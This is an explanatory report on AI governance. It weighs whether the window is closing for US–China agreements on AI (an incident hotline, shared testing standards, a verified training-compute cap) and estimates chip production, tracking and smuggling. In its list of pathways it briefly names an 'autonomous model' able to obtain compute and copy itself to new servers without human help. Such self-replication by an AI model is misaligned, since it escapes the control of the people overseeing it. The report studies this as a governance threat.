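# Signs That the Window for AI Coordination Is Closing

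## What a coordination window is and why it might close

In AI governance, coordination means an agreement among states or among companies to limit or steer how people build and use AI. A coordination window is a period when a given agreement is both enforceable and politically attainable. Some researchers believe the window for the more demanding agreements is closing, because chips, models and know-how are spreading and economies are coming to rely on AI. Others think such agreements are out of reach today and will stay so until a crisis changes minds. Still others doubt that strict limits on AI are worth having.

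The obstacles to an agreement depend on who the parties are. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) distinguished between what a company can promise by itself, what companies in democratic countries can agree with each other, and what governments can agree with rival governments. He noted that some agreements among companies are legally difficult without government support, and that rival states have trouble checking whether the others comply.

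Agreements also differ in how much they require. An incident channel, a direct line on which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents, requires little. A shared testing standard, which fixes how developers test models before release, requires more. A verified training limit, which caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model and lets each side check the other, requires the most. Each has its own window. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China. Amodei (2026) applauded these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, recounts that in the same month President Trump refused to back a slowdown of AI development and China's *Global Times* attacked Amodei's proposal as a scheme to hold China back.

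The two conditions in the definition can fail separately. Suppose that Washington and Beijing consider a ban on any model able to design a pandemic virus, and that nobody has trained one yet. Training it would take a very large data centre, which inspectors could find. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) judges such inspections workable but thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept them today. The ban is therefore more or less enforceable but politically unlikely. Now suppose that a developer trains the model anyway, and that it frightens both governments into agreeing to delete every copy. Model files are easy to copy, and Barnett points out that verifying their deletion is an unsolved problem. Both governments would then be willing to act, but neither could confirm that the other had complied.

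The "more or less" in that example is necessary because inspectors would know where to look but would not yet have the instruments they need. Devices that could tell from inside a data centre whether its chips are training a forbidden model are still prototypes and demonstrations. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them.

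### Training, weights and chips

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it, and after each batch the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the outputs. Inference means running the trained model. A developer trains a model once, or a few times with refinements, and then runs it for as long as people want to use it.

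Training compute is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as addition or multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the scientific assessment by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

A rough calculation shows how many chips a training run of 10^26 operations needs. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assuming each sustains 40% of its maximum, one chip would take 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 7,900 years. Thirty thousand chips would take a little over three months, and a hundred thousand about a month. This agrees with Barnett's statement that a frontier model may need 10,000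 or 100,000 chips to train.

Running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold all its weights at once. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen can hold such a model, with a few more needed for working space. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. Sixteen chips fit in a cabinet, whereas thirty thousand fill a data centre that draws tens of megawatts. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, because a company has to run many copies of the model at once.

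Most of the case for limiting training rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running one. To prevent a dangerous model from being trained, a government has to watch a modest number of very large sites. Once the model exists, the government has to watch every small cluster that can run it. This difference may shrink, though. "Reasoning" models already give better answers when they run for longer on each question, so some capability now comes from inference. Engineers are also learning to train one model across several sites.

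Chips come in many kinds, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). A chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two H100e. This lets analysts count Nvidia's chips together with those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The conversion is somewhat crude, because chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ in memory or in how quickly they exchange data with neighbouring chips.

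Control of a model's weights, its trained parameters, matters as much as control of chips. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers use the model over the internet, so it can refuse requests, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

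The chips themselves come out of a supply chain with very few firms at several of its stages:

- Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it.
- Fabrication plants, or fabs, use those machines to make the processors. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, to designs from Nvidia, AMD, Google and others.
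- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked in layers, so that data reach the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.
- Packaging plants join processor and memory into a finished chip, which goes into servers and then into data centres.

A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain held by so few firms or states that they can control or count what passes through it. Because a small number of fabs produce virtually all high-end AI chips, Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips that have already been sold, some of them to smugglers. Most existing computing capacity still sits in relatively few large data centres, but a small untracked share of a very large stock may be enough for a secret training run.

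### Who thinks the window is closing, and who does not

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments that one day want to restrain AI will still be able to. He describes many ways they could lose that ability, from untraceable chips to a society that cannot do without AI, and rates several as almost impossible to reverse. He argues from mechanisms and the direction of trends but does not measure how far any of them has gone, and he says nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much. He takes that uncertainty as a reason to act early, while precautions such as locating existing chips are still fairly cheap.

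In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at the London think tank Chatham House describe binding coordination on frontier AI as close to impossible at present, because neither the United States nor China will accept enforceable limits. They expect a real opening only after an AI crisis, much as the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 made nuclear safety conventions possible, and they warn that such openings soon close again.

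These two positions are compatible. Barnett worries mostly about whether governments will be able to enforce an agreement, while Wilkinson and colleagues worry mostly about whether they will want one. If both are right, the outlook is worse than either position suggests alone, because the crisis that persuades governments to negotiate could come after the chips and models have spread too far for an agreement to hold.

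Others think one side should get ahead before anyone negotiates. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) urged the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, chiefly by tightening export controls on chips, and predicted that safety talks would go better from that position. On this view, the closing window is the chance to secure the lead. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to promote their own policy agenda. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues instead that when two rivals are roughly level, each has to take the possibility of losing seriously, and calling off the race together starts to look attractive. A larger American lead over Chinese models would therefore be a good sign for coordination on the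 first theory and a bad sign on the second.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. They reject nonproliferation, meaning any policy that restricts who can obtain powerful AI, and prefer resilience through better defences in computer networks, tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and early warning systems. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add that nuclear controls worked as well as they did because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that restrictions delay the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most.

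Barnett, by contrast, considers chips such a bottleneck. But he also expects better training methods to undermine any cap on compute eventually, so the factual disagreement is smaller than it looks. For that reason, he would have governments restrict some AI research as well. Kapoor and Narayanan see the need to keep expanding restrictions as a reason not to start. Measurements can narrow the uncertainty about how long a cap would last, but whether the time gained justifies the loss of freedom is a question of values that can't be settled with indicators. Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every agreement. Their list of useful measures includes more international cooperation and the reporting of harmful incidents, so they would probably accept an incident channel.

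### Indicators, thresholds and points of no return

An indicator is something measurable whose change makes a given agreement easier or harder. Examples are the share of AI chips in large, known data centres and the number of months by which open-weight models trail the best closed model in capability. A threshold is a value of an indicator, chosen in advance, at which the judgement about the agreement changes. A point of no return is a state after which nobody can make a given agreement work without unacceptable expense or sacrifice.

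Many indicators have no such threshold. They show gradual erosion, in which the cost of an agreement rises steadily. Inspecting two hundred data centres costs more than inspecting fifty, and inspecting two thousand would cost more still, but no single additional site makes the task hopeless.

Agreements take time to negotiate and put into effect, so the measurement to watch for is the trigger point, the last point at which governments can start and still finish before the point of no return. Suppose a training limit fails once a developer can build a dangerous model with an amount of compute, C, that is small enough to escape monitoring. If the compute needed for such a model falls by a factor of r each year, and an agreement takes T years to set up, the trigger point is C × r^T. Barnett gives estimates of r from 3 to 60. If an agreement takes two years to set up, governments would have to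 start when the dangerous model still needs 9 times C on the slow estimate, and 3,600 times C on the fast one. An error in measuring the trend can therefore move the deadline by years.

Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise a point of no return before passing it, which is a serious objection to setting any thresholds at all. The objection is strongest against exact dates and weaker against estimating which way an indicator is moving and how fast, with a margin of error. A government that follows his advice to act early still needs some idea of how early.

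To test whether a particular window is closing, an analyst first names the agreement, since a hotline and a limit on training have different requirements. The analyst then works out what the agreement requires, such as which chips someone must be able to count or which governments must sign. For each requirement, the analyst measures an indicator, reports its uncertainty, and checks what the data leave out, such as smuggled chips or models that companies use internally and never release. The analyst sets thresholds and trigger points only after these steps, and finally tests the whole procedure on a past case with a known outcome. The attempt to bring atomic energy under international control between 1945 and 1949 is a good candidate because a second country acquired the bomb during that period.

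## Naming the agreement and what it needs

The same event can close the window for one agreement and leave it open for another. If several thousand AI chips were moved to buildings that no inspector knows about, a limit on training would become harder to enforce, but a hotline between Washington and Beijing would work as well as before, and both governments might want it more. Each of the three example agreements therefore needs its own list of requirements.

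### The two lighter agreements

Washington and Beijing have already begun work on an incident channel. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced in September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for "SI incidents" (SI stands for superintelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI), and China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

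For such a channel to work, several things must be true:

- Each government has an office that answers at any hour and has the authority to act on a warning.
- Companies report serious incidents to their own government quickly, since a government can't pass on what it hasn't heard.
- Both sides have roughly the same idea of what counts as serious. In the sentences announcing the channel, neither government defined an incident.
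- Each side expects that the other won't exploit an admission of failure.

None of this requires counting chips, and the main threat to it is hostility. Barnett expects that a direct military conflict between the two countries would make even basic diplomacy infeasible.

Bessent also said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That is less than a shared standard, because neither side promises to use the other's tests or to hold back a model that fails them. An effective standard would need tests that detect the dangerous capability, governments able to make every frontier developer run them, and results a rival could believe without seeing the model's weights.

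The tests are probably the weakest part at present. Barnett points out that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to turn into a level of risk. Timing also matters, because developers have to test an open-weight model before they release it, and a rule about release doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

### The verified training limit, part by part

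The most demanding example is a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. Barnett, one of its four authors, uses this draft in a later paper as the plan that governments could lose the chance to adopt. The draft describes its numbers as guesses and accepts that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. The proposal has five main parts.

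The agreement starts with a cap on training compute. This is a substitute for limiting what models can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The agreement would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to hand over their code, their data and an estimate of the compute, then wait for American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A lower cap of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them.

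This cap is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the largest training runs of 2025 probably used at least a hundred times the cap. Companies could keep running the models they have, but they couldn't train new ones at that scale.

To enforce the cap, governments have to know where the chips are. The draft would require owners to house any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would retain ownership of their chips and could use them remotely.

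The figure of 16 follows from the cap. At 8-bit precision and half its maximum speed, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, which is slow enough to make cheating impractical. More generally, if the cap is C and an illegal run must take at least t seconds, an unmonitored cluster can contain at most C / (10^15 × t) chips. With a two-year minimum, a cap of 10^24 allows 16 chips and a cap of 10^26 allows about 1,600. (This assumes that nobody can join many small clusters together for one training run.)

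The difference between a cap of 16 chips and one of 1,600 matters a great deal to inspectors. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their draft gives governments 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit, but a timetable in an appendix allows two years to find the smallest ones. The higher cap would spare inspectors the hardest part of the search, but it would also permit much more capable models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Even "a verified training limit" is therefore too vague a name, because versions with different caps need different things and have different windows.

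Finding the existing chips would achieve little if new ones went untracked, so the third part covers production. Inspectors would follow chips from the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory through packaging and sale to installation in a monitored data centre. Plants that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, which poses a diplomatic problem because China and the United States disagree about its status. The suggested solution is to copy the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency even though it doesn't belong to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

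The fourth part limits research, because a fixed cap would grow weaker every year as training methods improved. The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose training more efficient, spreads training across distant sites or improves AI chips. It would not restrict specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

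Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But they also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that a new approach to AI might require only a few researchers and ordinary computers. This is the hardest of the five parts to verify, because satellites can't photograph a better training algorithm the way they can a data centre.

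The last part is mutual inspection of the declared data centres, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so limiting a data centre to slow cables could let it run models but not train new ones. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

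The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected secret sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China, has to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto a search of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers. The draft also allows members to sabotage or bomb a violator's AI facilities as a last resort, which would make some governments reluctant to sign.

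All of this depends on nobody having already trained a dangerous model. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s has enough memory to run today's best open-weight models. Barnett accepts this because he doesn't consider existing models catastrophically dangerous. Governments would have to reassess that judgement with each new release.

The lighter agreements could be steps towards this one. Scher and colleagues list AI hotlines among the measures governments could take immediately, along with joint American and Chinese standards for testing whether models can help make biological weapons. Later steps in their hypothetical sequence include advance notice of large training runs and trials of chip monitoring.

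### Fifteen ways to lose the training limit

Barnett describes fifteen developments, which he calls pathways, that would make this plan harder or impossible. He sorts them into four groups and rates how far governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | | Governments can't track existing chips; governments can't track new chip production | Operators subvert the monitoring of chips |
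| Erosion of the compute cap | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of an autonomous model | | |
| Political feasibility | | Society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | AI companies' influence; states refuse verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

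Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Inference scaling means getting better results from a model by running it for longer. Distributed training spreads one training run across many separate clusters, which might let a developer get around the 16-chip limit. An autonomous model here means one that could obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers without human help.

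Barnett rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse. All five involve information, either training methods people have learned or model weights they have copied. He thinks governments could still recover, with some difficulty, from lost chips and failed diplomacy.

The pathways also affect each other, and Barnett's table of these links shows whether one pathway causes another or makes its effects worse. One chain begins with untracked chips. If a country's rivals suspect that it has a large hidden stock, they will want to search more places, including military sites, and the country becomes more likely to refuse inspections. Nobody can then check whether it has a secret research programme, so the research restrictions fail. Researchers find more efficient training methods, until the hidden chips are enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and nobody can prove afterwards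 that every copy is gone.

Barnett treats the first link as an aggravation and the other three as possible direct causes. The chain also loops back, because refusing inspections makes the untracked chips a bigger problem.

Barnett rates refused verification as reversible and the development of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A government that refused inspections could accept them within a year and still be too late, because its researchers might have developed a dangerous model in the meantime. Barnett rates each pathway separately, so the ratings understate the danger of leaving a reversible problem in place. According to his table, eight of the other pathways contribute to refused verification and nine to the development of a dangerous model.

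### How far the argument goes

Barnett's institute favours halting the development of superintelligence, and he tests the institute's own plan. The plan sets a low cap and a tight cluster limit, so it would fail sooner than a looser agreement. Someone who wanted a cap of 10^26 could accept hundreds of small clusters going unmonitored.

The ratings are also judgements, not measurements, and Barnett doesn't define them in years or money. His text says that the widespread proliferation of hardware might be effectively irreversible, while his table rates the same pathway as difficult. There is also a case for a milder rating. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so an untracked stock would lose value if governments kept control of new production. Algorithmic progress weakens that case, since it lets old chips train better models.

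Barnett's table doesn't give probabilities for the links between pathways. As an illustration, if each of the four links in the chain from untracked chips to a dangerous model had an even chance of holding, the whole chain would happen one time in sixteen. Many other routes lead to the same result, so the overall risk is higher than the risk from any one chain, but the table can't show how much higher.

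Most governments don't want a halt, but Barnett argues that the fifteen pathways still concern them, because slowing AI development or steering it towards safer methods requires largely the same monitoring as stopping it. A government that wants developers to use a particular safety technique has to know who is training models and how. A country that slows down alone risks falling behind, so it will want proof that its rivals have slowed down too.

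This reply is convincing where a government needs a high level of assurance. Barnett concedes that it is weaker elsewhere, because comprehensive monitoring of training may not be relevant to a system based on legal liability, or to one in which companies report the results of their own safety frameworks. By the same reasoning, an incident channel could survive most of the fifteen pathways. How much monitoring a testing standard needs depends on its terms. If known developers only have to publish their test results, it needs little. If the standard is meant to guarantee that nobody releases an untested model, governments have to be able to find every developer capable of training one, which begins to require the same chip tracking as a training limit.

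Eight indicators cover most of what the three agreements need. Two need defining. An AI agent is a running AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision. Dependence is how much would be lost if AI were frozen at its present level or withdrawn, not how much people use it. In the table below, "high" means that an unfavourable reading could defeat the agreement by itself, "some" means that it would make the agreement more burdensome or less useful, and "low" means that it would make little difference. These ratings are also judgements.

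| Indicator | Incident channel | Shared testing standard | Verified training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip control | Low | Some: helps to find developers who avoid the tests | High: inspectors must find nearly all large clusters |
| Compute needed for a dangerous model | Low | Some: affects how many developers the tests must cover | High: determines the cap and the cluster limit |
| Spread of capability | Some: incidents may start outside both countries | High: developers can't recall open weights that fail a test | High: small clusters can run a released model |
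| Number of actors | Low: two governments can start | High: every frontier developer must take part | High: one capable state outside the agreement could break it |
| AI agents | Some: more incidents, with less certainty about who caused them | Some: tests must cover long tasks with tools | High: agents that do AI research undermine limits on human researchers |
| Dependence | Low | Some: delaying a release becomes more expensive | High: raises the cost of a freeze, and of switching chips off |
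| Rivalry | Some: war could silence the channel, but tension makes it more useful | Some: each side doubts the other's results | High: each side must admit the other's inspectors |
| Political will | Some: both governments have already agreed to set one up | High: governments must be willing to hold back a model | High: leaders must accept limits that they reject today |

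## Measuring control of the chip supply

Of the three example agreements, the verified training limit depends most on control of the chip supply. A country that holds a chokepoint in that supply can deny chips to a rival. It can also count chips by recording how many leave the factory and where they go. Since 2022 the United States has used its chokepoints mainly to deny chips. An agreement with China would depend mainly on counting them, because each side would keep its chips and have to show the other where they were.

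### Denying and counting

Chinese production of AI chips weakens American export bans, and once Chinese factories make enough good chips, the bans no longer limit what Chinese companies can train. It could still be possible to count the chips, because China has few advanced fabs, and each is an enormous building that takes years to construct. If Beijing accepted inspectors at those plants, they could record every chip that leaves. Without inspectors, outsiders have to estimate the number, because Chinese-made chips don't appear in American export records.

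Smuggling does more harm to chip counts. A smuggled chip is in the manufacturer's records at first but then vanishes from them, so inspectors can't trace it through the factory. According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, most of the Chinese sellers whom journalists interviewed confirmed using shell companies abroad and simple tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. Smuggled chips are hardest to recover when they are scattered in small lots.

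Licensed exports and rentals weaken efforts to deny access to chips, but they do little to hinder efforts to count them. An export licence names the buyer. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can use them, but the chips stay in a known building. Inspectors would still need to find out who was using them and for what.

Denying chips to a country can also make them harder to count, because a ban makes smuggling profitable. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, according to a source in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That was about three times the price a year earlier.

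A country that can refuse to sell chips can also attach conditions to selling them. CNAS proposes requiring foreign buyers of American chips to prove periodically that the chips are not in China. A similar condition could one day apply to chips inside China, with Beijing accepting monitoring in exchange for supply. Beijing would have less reason to accept as Chinese chips improve, so domestic production may eventually also make the chips in China harder to count.

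### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend line, and SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes the processors. Huawei doesn't publish a reliable count of its output, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated production from the supply of memory. Epoch worked out how much memory Huawei could get from each source in 2026, matched each source to the Ascend model that could use it, and added up the chips.

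| Ascend model | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Samsung HBM stockpiled before US controls of December 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million chips, or about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch counts each 950 as about half an H100, and its totals imply a value of about 0.8 for the older 910C, which has larger processors. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100e because each is far more powerful than an H100. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

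Some of these inputs are weak. Epoch inferred the quantity of smuggled memory from unexplained jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. But smuggled memory supports a fairly small part of the total, and the *Wall Street Journal* separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. An earlier estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) also put China far behind, with output at 1 to 2% of American production in 2026.

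High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the main limit on Huawei's production of Ascend processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of these processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Huawei can't get enough HBM for that many. Only 240,000 of its 2026 chips use Chinese HBM, and Epoch expects its stockpile of foreign HBM to run out during the year.

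To see how the limit will change, Epoch considered only the chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM and split the gap with Nvidia into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory should fall to 11 times, because CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. But Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, so the total gap would still be about 100 times. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100e a year from Chinese HBM, and Nvidia would make nearly 100 million.

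Huawei's chips fall further behind because export controls keep SMIC from buying EUV lithography machines. Epoch expects Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, to fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area throughout the decade. Huawei can put more silicon into each package, but so can Nvidia. Huawei also plans to stack processors on top of each other, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to do so.

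Epoch offers only a rough scenario for 2030. If China's memory industry grows faster than analysts expect and reaches 18 times its end-of-2026 HBM capacity, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. That is still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

These comparisons use the chips' advertised arithmetic speed. In practice, Huawei's Ascend chips are probably weaker than these figures suggest, because their software is less mature. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips and had to go back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. But the gap could narrow, because Chinese companies that have to use Ascend chips will find and report the software's faults.

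Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's helps show whether denying China chips is working, and by Epoch's figures it is. Huawei's total output matters more for enforcing a training limit. Its output for 2026 is about thirty times the 30,000 H100s needed for a three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP, which is enough for many large runs even if poor software wastes half the performance. The United States can therefore stay far ahead of China in chips and still be unable to enforce a training limit without inspectors in Chinese factories.

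The number of factories inspectors would have to visit is uncertain. SMIC is trying to raise its output of its most advanced processors fivefold in two years, and Huawei is adding two plants of its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The ownership of the Huawei plants is unclear, which would complicate any declaration of sites. Inspectors would also want to visit the makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because it is the scarcest part and its factories are a good place to check whether the declared number of finished chips is plausible.

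### A large share of a small market

Reports that Huawei dominates the Chinese market may seem to contradict Epoch's figures. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei was on track for the largest share of that market. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers together would take about half of it.

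Epoch puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production at about 80%. If Chinese suppliers have half the market, Huawei has about 40%. Now suppose that only half of the expected imports arrive. Chinese suppliers then have two-thirds of the market, and Huawei has 53% without making a single extra chip. (This mixes shares of computing power with shares of sales, so it is only a rough guide.)

Huawei's share of the Chinese market can pass one half while its output stays below 4% of Nvidia's, because the market share compares Huawei only with what else Chinese customers can legally buy, while Nvidia sells to the whole world. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia's data centre business took in $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October. At that rate, it earns Huawei's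 yearly figure in about ten days.

A rising market share for Huawei is therefore poor evidence that denial is failing. If the share rises because foreign chips have disappeared, it may even be evidence that denial is working. Huawei's output, measured in H100e, is a better indicator.

### Estimating what smugglers move

Nobody has a record of smuggled chips, so every figure for them comes from a model. The most detailed model is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Smuggled chips have to leave the legal supply chain and then reach users in China, so Epoch estimated the total once from the chips leaving and once from the chips arriving.

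The diversion estimate starts with indictments and news reports about chips that went missing on the way to legal buyers in 2024 and 2025. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them make up nearly 90% of the total, and the allegations are largely unproven in court:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth of servers arrived. Epoch counts the whole case as 141,000 H100e.
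- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 chips as 111,000 H100e, and its model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

Epoch then adjusts for false or exaggerated reports by treating about 80% of the reported volume as real. It also adjusts for undetected smuggling, with a central assumption that about 25% of diverted chips are detected. This rate is largely a guess by analogy with figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch argues that detection should be easier for chips than for some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

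A simplified calculation shows how much the smuggling estimate depends on the detection rate. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all the smaller cases add up to about 190,000 H100e. Multiplying by 0.8 to account for reporting errors leaves about 150,000. If a quarter of smuggling comes to light, the true total is about 600,000. If a tenth does, it is 1.5 million, and if 80% does, it is 190,000. Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone therefore produces nearly the whole range. Epoch's main text gives an interval of 10 to 80% for this rate, but a note gives 10 to 60%.

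The resale estimate starts with dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise openly. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch multiplies a range for the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a range for each dealer's yearly sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips). It allows for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with an even wider interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

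Epoch averages the two, giving more weight to diversion, and estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's.

The two estimates are not fully independent, because five smuggling cases appear in both, and some of the same chips may too. Epoch acknowledges that averaging random draws also makes the combined interval narrower than either original interval. The true uncertainty may therefore be wider than the published range.

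The earlier estimate from CNAS covers only 2024 and gives a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's figure for the same year is 169,000 chips. The similarity only modestly supports either number, since Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. The gap is wider in H100e, with 159,000 for Epoch and 103,000 for CNAS, because Epoch assumes that a larger share of the chips were newer models. Epoch's H100e estimate for 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024, partly because smugglers had moved to Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell generation.

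Documents can confirm that smuggling happens but reveal little about its scale. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and found 56 restricted American chips at Chinese universities and research institutes. Epoch's estimate for all of 2025 is 280,000 chips. The two figures don't conflict, because universities are small buyers, but anyone who relied on public contracts would miss almost all smuggled chips.

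China's total stock is also uncertain, which affects the claim that a third of it was smuggled. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the known sources of supply and reached about 2.8 million H100e, which would make 660,000 smuggled H100e closer to a quarter. A companion analysis by ChinaTalk worked from the needs of Chinese AI models and reached the same total, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on an assumption about how much the chips are used. The companion analysis found a minimum of about 558,000 H100e, then assumed that the whole stock is only 20% busy. At 40%, its estimate would be 1.4 million.

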